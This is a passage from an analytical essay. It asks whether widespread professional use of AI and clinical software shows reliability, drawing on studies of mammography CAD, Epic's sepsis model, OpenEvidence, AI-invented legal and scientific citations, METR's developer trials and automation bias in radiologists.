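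The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice came out nine years after approval. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes how Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, 32% more women had to come back for further tests and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear effect on early detection of cancer. The researchers estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women came back for unnecessary tests and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

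CAD's defenders had some evidence. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported on a 2008 study by Gromet's group, in which CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that most practices couldn't afford to have two radiologists read every image, whereas CAD was widely available. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), randomly assigned 31,057 women to test whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The two arrangements performed similarly, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. Critics of Fenton's study could also say that its radiologists were new to CAD and mostly reading film.

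Lehman and colleagues addressed those last two objections. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of women without cancer when they used CAD and 91.4% when they didn't, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams either way. None of these differences was statistically significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

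The 107 radiologists who used CAD for only some mammograms caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The difference was significant, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution because it comes from a subgroup. The study also wasn't randomised, so radiologists may have saved CAD for the harder images. Even so, these figures show little if any sign of the benefit that 74% use might suggest.

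Radiologists may still have had good reasons to like CAD. Lehman and colleagues allow that it might have improved workflow or shortened the search for faint calcifications. But radiologists could hardly have learned from experience whether it made them more accurate. On the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each one.

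In a commentary that accompanied Lehman's study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* is adapted from that commentary. None of this counts against the newer deep-learning systems for mammography, which work differently and have their own trials.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic Systems that predicts it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The model comes with Epic's record software, so a hospital that already runs Epic doesn't have to find a separate product and connect it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports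 that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, but they were only 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

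The gap came mostly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more patients with sepsis, and the model was already missing two thirds of them.

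A sepsis warning is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan to see whether Epic's model gave such warnings. It treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy with and without the predictions made after those signs.

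| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a high score could mean that a doctor had already started treating the patient. The alert would look correct to that doctor, and in a sense it was, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

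Epic disputed the implication. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations using other workflows had published on the model's positive impact on patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

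Clinicians did notice some of the problems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's failures. That system would still count as a user in any survey of hospitals. OpenEvidence therefore has a point when it says that nobody can bundle doctors' daily use into a workflow, since staff may not rely on a model even when a vendor gets it into their hospital by bundling it.

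In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. For predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

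False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a better version, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The University of Michigan used the first version for its alerts until late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. Hospitals may have had decent reasons to wait, since installing a new model and training staff takes work, and a poor warning system may seem better than none. But both versions were widely used even though one was much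 better, so someone who knew only that hundreds of hospitals used "the Epic sepsis model" couldn't have told whether it was a good model or a poor one.

### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital's decision to keep a model would be better evidence of reliability if the hospital had first tested the model on data from its own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals got models from the developer of their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% reported testing them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% reported testing them for bias in the same way. So about 40% of all US hospitals used predictive models and reported testing their accuracy locally, while about 25% used them without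 reporting such a test.

These figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, and testing has probably become more common since. The answers don't show how good the tests were, or whether any hospital dropped a model that failed. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that got them from their record vendor. This is a problem for the argument from use, because vendors' models spread most easily and hospitals are less likely to check them.

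Generative AI may be spreading in a similar way. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their record software. Adoption was more common among hospitals using Epic.

Another hospital's good experience is only a partial substitute for a local test. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the threshold score for catching 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

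### When convenience and accuracy go together

A defender of the argument from use can reply that accuracy makes a tool more convenient, because users save more time when they have less to correct. In the memo example, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time brings the average down to 23 minutes, while one that is wrong 40% of the time brings it down only to 44. Finding another reason for a tool's popularity also doesn't show that the tool is bad. It leaves an onlooker about as unsure of the tool's quality as they were before learning that it was popular. The evidence that CAD failed to help radiologists came from the studies of mammograms, not from the payment rules.

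Popularity can be weak evidence of reliability even when people choose tools for convenience and ignore accuracy. Suppose 80% of reliable tools and 50% of unreliable ones are convenient, and that convenient tools become widely used with probability 0.9 and inconvenient ones with probability 0.2, regardless of accuracy. Wide use then has a probability of 0.76 for reliable tools and 0.55 for unreliable ones, a ratio of about 1.4. Trying a tool and finding it convenient is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and for someone who already knows the tool is convenient, its popularity adds no further evidence.

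Use is better evidence of reliability when people can easily switch to something else. A lawyer who catches and has to correct the mistakes of two equally quick and cheap tools will probably come to prefer the one that is wrong less often. A hospital that dislikes its sepsis model has to buy or build another and fit it into its records system, so it may keep a model it wouldn't choose again. The physicians in the NOHARM experiment had a free choice, so in this respect OpenEvidence's data from it are better evidence than a count of hospitals with a model installed.

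Repeated use is better evidence of reliability than a first try, provided that people have seen the tool fail and could have stopped using it. When an employer requires a tool, its use is weaker evidence than the choices staff make freely, such as which alerts they act on and whether they keep using the tool after the requirement ends.

Professionals' use of a tool is most informative after an outside reason for using it disappears. If Medicare had stopped paying for CAD in 2008 and radiologists had kept using it for three quarters of mammograms at their own expense, that would have been far better evidence than the 74% figure was. The closest available comparison is from 2001, before the payment went up, when radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. CAD had been approved only three years earlier, though, so they may not have had time to judge it.

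## Errors that professionals do not notice

Even if professionals chose their tools purely for accuracy, they could judge accuracy only by the errors they notice. When a doctor says that an AI tool has never given a wrong answer, the tool may have made no errors, or it may have made several that the doctor took for good advice. The strength of the doctor's satisfaction as evidence depends on the share of a system's errors that its users notice (the detection rate), which hardly anyone measures.

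### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of no errors in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If the true error rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing an error would have been at least 95%. After 10,000 uses without an error, the upper bound is 0.03%, which would be excellent for almost any professional purpose.

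That calculation assumes that users notice every error. If they notice only a share $d$ of them, each use produces a noticed error with probability $pd$, and the same steps give

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

| Share of errors that users notice | Upper bound on the error rate after 10,000 uses with no noticed error |
|---|---|
| All | 0.03% |
| One in ten | 0.3% |
| One in fifty | 1.5% |
| One in five hundred | 15% |

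If users notice one error in fifty, their 10,000 uses are worth no more than 200 uses by someone who catches everything.

The likelihood ratio also shrinks when users miss errors. If a good tool is wrong 0.1% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, a user who catches every error has a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 uses of the good tool, but only about a 0.004% chance with the bad one. A clean record is therefore about 15,000 times as likely with the good tool. For a user who catches one error in fifty, the chances are 99% and 82%, so a clean record is only 1.2 times as likely with the good tool.

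Users can't tell from experience what share of a tool's errors they catch, because they don't know about the ones they missed. To find that share, somebody has to independently check a sample of the tool's answers, including answers that users were happy with. But that check also measures the tool's error rate directly, so there is then much less need for the users' opinion.

The detection rate can also fall as a tool gets better. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. Fifty are invented references, of which users catch 45, and fifty are misreadings of real references, of which they catch one. If the company then eliminates invented references, users will notice one error instead of 46, and the tool will seem almost perfect even though it still makes 50 errors.

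Doctors may have missed errors in how OpenEvidence uses its references, because a doctor who sees a real article from a good journal under an answer may not check whether it supports the answer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 150 standard questions to OpenEvidence and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. By the rule of three, the upper bound on fabricated references is 0.06%. Counting the 150 questions instead gives 2%, which may be safer because references in the same answer may not be independent. Either bound is reassuring about fabrication, but Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported what OpenEvidence said about them.

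### What makes errors visible

People notice errors most easily when the consequences come quickly. A programmer who runs faulty code may see it crash within seconds. A doctor who gives the wrong antibiotic may see that the fever hasn't gone after two days. But a mistake in advice about preventing heart attacks may result in a heart attack ten years later, in a patient who might have had one anyway.

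A checkable source helps even users who don't know the answer, if they open it. They may not, since checking uses up some of the time the tool saved. In litigation, the other side will often check, because it gains by finding a mistake. Few doctors have anyone with that motive reading their prescriptions.

Users who know the subject may also recognise an error, as physicians did with the pneumonia model's ratings of asthma patients, but users often ask a question because they don't know the subject.

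### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

The October 2026 study of OpenEvidence in JAMA, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, has far better data on lasting use than the company's press release did. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), the average active user went from 18 questions a month to almost 40. Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence* that 90% of users return the next month. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena contrasts this uptake with that of electronic health records, which doctors adopted slowly, and in large numbers only after government regulation.

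OpenEvidence had claimed that physicians don't return to tools that fail them. The study shows that physicians do return to OpenEvidence, which is probably good evidence that the tool is quick and often helpful. But the study has no data on accuracy, so it can't show how often the tool failed them.

What clinicians ask about affects how soon they would learn of a mistake. Gesund.at reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, 14.1% about drug information and 13.9% about diagnosis. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers have done the least testing on treatment and management, the most common category. A wrong treatment can also be hard to recognise afterwards, as with vertebroplasty.

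Nonalgorithmic reports that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. Suppose the tool is equally accurate inside and outside a doctor's field, and doctors catch half of its errors in their own field but only 5% of those outside it. Doctors who ask 35% of their questions outside their field would notice about 34% of the tool's errors, while those who ask 88% outside it would notice about 10%. The second group would notice fewer than a third as many errors per question and might honestly report that the tool is better.

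The 88% probably overstates the problem for emergency doctors, whose job includes the urgent side of nearly every specialty. An emergency doctor knows more about the heart than a dermatologist does. As Nonalgorithmic says, a consultation helps most with questions outside a doctor's specialty. A tool could do a great deal of good on those questions while its users remain poor judges of how often it is wrong.

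Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence the most, about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Gesund.at reports that the researchers suspect the reasons are familiarity with digital tools and changes in how doctors acquire knowledge. A recent graduate may know the latest guidelines better than an older colleague, but has seen fewer patients and so has less experience to check an answer against.

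Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot notes that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These ties would be a serious worry if the study had claimed that the answers were accurate, but they matter less for counts of users and questions, which only the company could have supplied. The accompanying editorial warned that a citation does not validate an answer, since a tool can cite a real article and still misinterpret it or apply it to the wrong patient.

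### Calibration debt

Good experiences can also make users less likely to notice the next error. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. In their account, people rely on a system more each time it seems to work, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. People may then not notice the gap until an error does real harm.

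Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a perspective and don't estimate how common it is, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose a doctor asks a tool 40 questions a month, roughly the average on OpenEvidence, and the tool is wrong 1% of the time. At first the doctor checks every answer and recognises half of the errors, or about one every five months. After a year of seeing few errors, the doctor checks only one answer in ten and notices an error about once every four years. The tool is as reliable as before, but the doctor now notices a tenth as many errors, which seems to confirm that they were right to check less.

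In the earlier calculation, each further year of use counted as another test that an unreliable tool might fail. But if users check the tool's answers less each year, later years are weaker tests than earlier ones, even if the number of questions keeps rising.

It is less clear whether relying on a tool also weakens the knowledge people need to check it. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment by Scarampi and colleagues, who scanned the brains of 36 young adults while they looked at pictures. When the researchers promised a reminder at the test, the participants' brain activity mostly resembled their activity when told to forget the pictures. Remembering pictures for a few moments is very different from practising medicine, and the researchers consider it sensible not to memorise what a reliable store already holds. But people who memorise none of that information cannot use their own memory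 to check the store for errors.

### Wrong doses and missing reports

Pharmacists have found errors in OpenEvidence by asking it questions whose answers they could work out. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. OpenEvidence made mistakes in recommending doses of a heart medication, including one dose that was dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. According to *Article of Interest* (2026) from WHSLA, a Wisconsin association of health librarians, other research has largely overlooked such errors in summarising sources.

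Bergsbaken and colleagues found the errors by comparing the answers with other evidence. A busy doctor looking up a forgotten dose may not do that, particularly when the answer comes with references. The study shows that serious errors occur, but it used only a handful of chosen questions, so it can't be used to estimate their frequency.

Other pharmacists have found more favourable results. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) reports on a study by Ipema and colleagues, who asked five AI tools 30 questions. OpenEvidence scored highest of the five, at 17.8 out of 25, but pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than any tool's. In a study by Surbaugh and Moeller, OpenEvidence gave the right dosing advice for long-acting antipsychotic injections 95% of the time, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. It got one question wrong, which implies a test of about 20 questions. One error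 in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%, which would be far too high for doctors to act on its doses without checking.

Even when a doctor notices an error, other people learn about it only if the doctor reports it. Studies of drugs and hospital care suggest most harm goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions never reached the reporting systems. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Often the staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report.

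These figures aren't about AI, and a doctor may find it easier to click a thumbs-down button than to fill in a form about a drug. But a vendor or regulator will hear of an AI error that harms a patient only if someone notices the error and reports it. If doctors notice half of the errors and report 14% of those, 7% are reported. Ten thousand uses without a report would then put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.4%, which is 14 times the 0.03% we would get by assuming that every error is reported. A hospital that has heard no complaints about its AI system should probably find out how often its staff report problems of any kind before it treats the lack of complaints as evidence that the system is reliable.

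### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are better placed than doctors to find errors, because a legal brief cites its sources and an opponent has a reason to look them up. This creates a public record of errors that has no real equivalent in medicine.

The French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in filings. In late January 2026 it held 912 cases and was still growing. To be included, a case needs a court finding or implication that someone relied on invented material, not just an allegation, although Charlotin makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database isn't meant to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

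Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the database to study US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, and found 114 involving lawyers or paralegals and another 160 involving people who represented themselves. In each of the 114, the opposing side, the court or both had identified inaccuracies that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% were small firms of up to 25 lawyers. Only 34 cases named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, and Westlaw's AI tools, which are made for legal research, appeared in six.

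Lawyers in these cases signed and filed documents with errors that a quick search would have exposed, and many hadn't understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Professionals who can check a source therefore don't always do so. Sometimes they trust a reputable name instead. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a 2026 case in the database, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that had come from Bloomberg Law. The court found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions.

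Courts also catch invented cases much more easily than misread ones. An opponent only has to search for a case to show that it doesn't exist, and the lawyer who cited it can hardly argue that it does. Showing that a brief misreads a real case requires reading the decision and understanding the argument. The lawyer can then reply that their reading is reasonable, and judges are used to lawyers who stretch a precedent in their client's favour. A misreading doesn't point to AI in particular, so even a judge who spots one may blame the lawyer's judgement, and the case may never enter the database.

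The database fits this explanation. Of its 50 most recent entries in late January 2026, 47 involved fabricated material, usually an invented case. Seventeen involved misrepresented material, but all of these also involved fabrications or false quotations. This is probably because an invented case prompts someone to examine the rest of the brief, although AI tools may instead invent cases more often than they misread them. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. An automatic checker that Charlotin developed found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

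It is tempting to treat 912 cases as proof that AI is unreliable in legal work, or to treat 114 as proof that it is very reliable, given how many lawyers use it. Neither follows, because the database has no denominator. If US lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in the period that Pfefferkorn studied, 114 bad ones would be about 0.01%. If they filed 20,000, it would be about 0.6%. If courts caught only one bad document in ten, both rates would be ten times higher. These are invented numbers, but nobody has published the real ones. (Tests of legal research tools do give error rates, because the testers choose how many questions to ask.)

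The same problem affects comparisons over time and between firms. The number of cases could double because AI has become worse or because twice as many lawyers use it. Small firms' 90% share might mean that they are careless, that large firms have staff who check citations before filing, or simply that many US lawyers work alone or in small firms. Much legal work is also never checked by an opponent. When a lawyer uses AI to write a client a memo about a contract, no judge reads the memo unless the contract later leads to a lawsuit.

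### Invented references and false discoveries in science

Scientific papers cite sources too, and invented references get through even though reviewers are supposed to look for faults before publication. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding at least 100 invented references across 51 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined papers from three large conferences on language processing and found almost 300, mostly from 2025, with at least one reference that did not exist.

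The researchers at these conferences understand language models better than almost anyone, and several people had read each paper. But reviewers read mainly for the method and results, and few look up every reference. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, although anyone can check whether a reference exists.

GPTZero searched a known set of accepted papers, so its results can be expressed as a rate, unlike those in the court database. About 1% of the papers contained an invented reference. This isn't the error rate of any AI tool, because some authors presumably didn't use AI for their references and others corrected the mistakes before submitting. The organisers of NeurIPS pointed out that one false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. But it does suggest that nobody checked that part of the paper, and other parts may have gone unchecked too.

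An error that leaves no false reference behind can last much longer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active. Each scan divides the brain into many thousands of small volumes, some of which will seem active by chance, so researchers use statistical software to tell real activity from noise. Neuroscientists had used the most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, for many years when Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested them in *Cluster failure* (2016).

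Eklund and colleagues used brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They repeatedly divided these people into random groups and ran the software to look for differences in brain activity between the groups. Because the groups were random, the software should have reported a difference in only about 5% of the comparisons. With some common settings for finding clusters of active volumes, it reported one in up to 70%. The main cause was that the statistical methods relied on wrong assumptions about how noise spreads across the brain. Eklund and colleagues also found a programming error in AFNI that had made false findings more likely for 15 years.

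Competent neuroscientists used these packages without noticing the errors, because a false cluster of brain activity looked just like a discovery. They could often think of a reason why that part of the brain should be active, and they had no quick way to learn that it wasn't. Eklund and colleagues noticed the problem because they built a test whose right answer they already knew, which thousands of ordinary studies had not done.

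The damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. *Cluster failure* originally questioned some 40,000 studies but later withdrew that number, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the most badly affected methods. Stricter settings gave error rates much closer to 5%. So the packages were reasonably reliable for some analyses and very unreliable for others, and counting the laboratories that used them would not have shown which. Other experts eventually exposed the problem after widespread use alone had failed to, which supports the reliabilists' view that debate and testing matter.

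### Programmers who thought they were faster

Professionals can also be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

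Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Most of them kept using Cursor after the study.

Programmers usually get quick feedback on whether their code works. But they do each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. They may also have found the work less tiring with AI and mistaken this for speed, or they may have accepted taking somewhat longer because the work was more comfortable. In that case their continued use was reasonable, but it still isn't evidence that the tool made them faster.

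The trial was small, and the 19% slowdown has a wide margin of error, from about 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI now makes programmers faster. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is likely to be the more lasting finding.

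METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten programmers from the first study took part, along with 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

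The programmers who held tasks back may well have been right that AI would save them a lot of time on those tasks. But the programmers in the first study had also believed that AI was saving them time, and most of them kept using it. That belief was wrong in early 2025 and probably right by 2026, so METR could not have told the two situations apart by asking programmers or counting how many used AI.

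## Automation bias in those who check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Even a professional who reads every answer carefully can miss errors, because seeing a tool's answer changes what people notice in a case. If the bias is strong, a doctor may approve of a tool's answers partly because the doctor saw them before making up their own mind.

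*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, for example by prescribing the wrong dose because a chatbot suggested it. They make errors of omission when they miss something the system didn't flag, such as a tumour the software left unmarked. Errors of omission are probably harder to learn from, since the user has no bad advice to look back on.

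### How advice changes the check

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a written case that researchers gave to doctors in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited a muscle test that the doctors had never received. The researchers had planted this error.

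A doctor who read the case without help might start from the drooping eyelids and think about what causes them, but one who sees the suggestion first is more likely to start by asking whether the woman has ALS. Weakness and trouble swallowing both fit ALS, so the doctor soon finds some support for it. The doctor then looks only for signs that bear on ALS, and may never work through the other possible diseases. The antibodies point to a different disease, but a doctor who is already fairly convinced may treat them as an oddity. If the last twenty suggestions were right, the doctor may hardly check this one.

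The evidence for these steps is uneven. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues seem to make people search less hard for other information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. This is a problem for a tool like OpenEvidence, since many of its users' questions fall outside their own fields.

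People may also fail to adjust their trust as they gain experience. Ventura and colleagues had 418 British adults assess an AI system's verdicts on 15 skin lesions, and offered them a bonus for accurately estimating how good the verdicts were. Participants' trust didn't get any closer to matching the system's performance over the 15 cases. They had little to learn from, since they weren't doctors and never learned the true diagnoses, but professionals often don't learn the right answer either.

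These effects may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### What an acceptance rate can show

A vendor can easily count how often users accept a tool's outputs, and a high acceptance rate looks like a series of small endorsements. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the share of right outputs that users accept, and $w$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is

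$$A = (1-e)\,r + e\,w = r - e\,(r-w)$$

Suppose users accept 97% of right outputs. The table compares users who accept most wrong outputs with users who accept few of them.

| Share of wrong outputs that users accept | Acceptance of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time | Acceptance of a tool that is wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 92.7% | 84.0% |

When users accept 70% of wrong outputs, tripling the error rate from 5% to 15% lowers the overall acceptance rate by only 2.7 percentage points, a drop that a redesigned screen or a busy month could easily hide. When they accept 10% of wrong outputs, the overall rate falls by 8.7 points. A less accurate tool can even have a higher acceptance rate if its users are less careful. The less careful users here accept 93.0% of outputs from a tool that is wrong 15% of the time, while the more careful users accept 92.7%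 from one that is wrong 5% of the time.

Someone who knows the acceptance rate and wants the error rate can rearrange the formula:

$$e = \frac{r-A}{r-w}$$

A hospital might know that its staff accept 93% of an AI tool's outputs overall and 97% of the correct ones. The tool could then be wrong 4.6% of the time if staff accept 10% of wrong outputs, 15% of the time if they accept 70%, or 57% of the time if they accept 90%. The hospital can't tell which without finding out how often its staff accept wrong outputs.

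Signal detection theory gives a standard way to measure this. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model checking in their work on tests of how well people work with AI. It separates a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from their general willingness to accept. The usual measure of ability is

$$d' = z(r) - z(w)$$

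where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Users who accept 97% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones score about 3.2, and those who accept 70% of wrong ones score about 1.4. Users who accept right and wrong outputs equally often score 0, even if they spend a long time on each.

Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override AI systems as a possible safety indicator. Override rates have the same problem as acceptance rates, since one is 100% minus the other. They become much more useful if someone also establishes which outputs were wrong.

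Low acceptance is hard to interpret too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low use may partly reflect messages that needed no reply. Use rose from 12% to 20% after people improved the model's instructions, which suggests that acceptance depends at least somewhat on quality.

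### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest measurement of automation bias in experts comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the product was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the system, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

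| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

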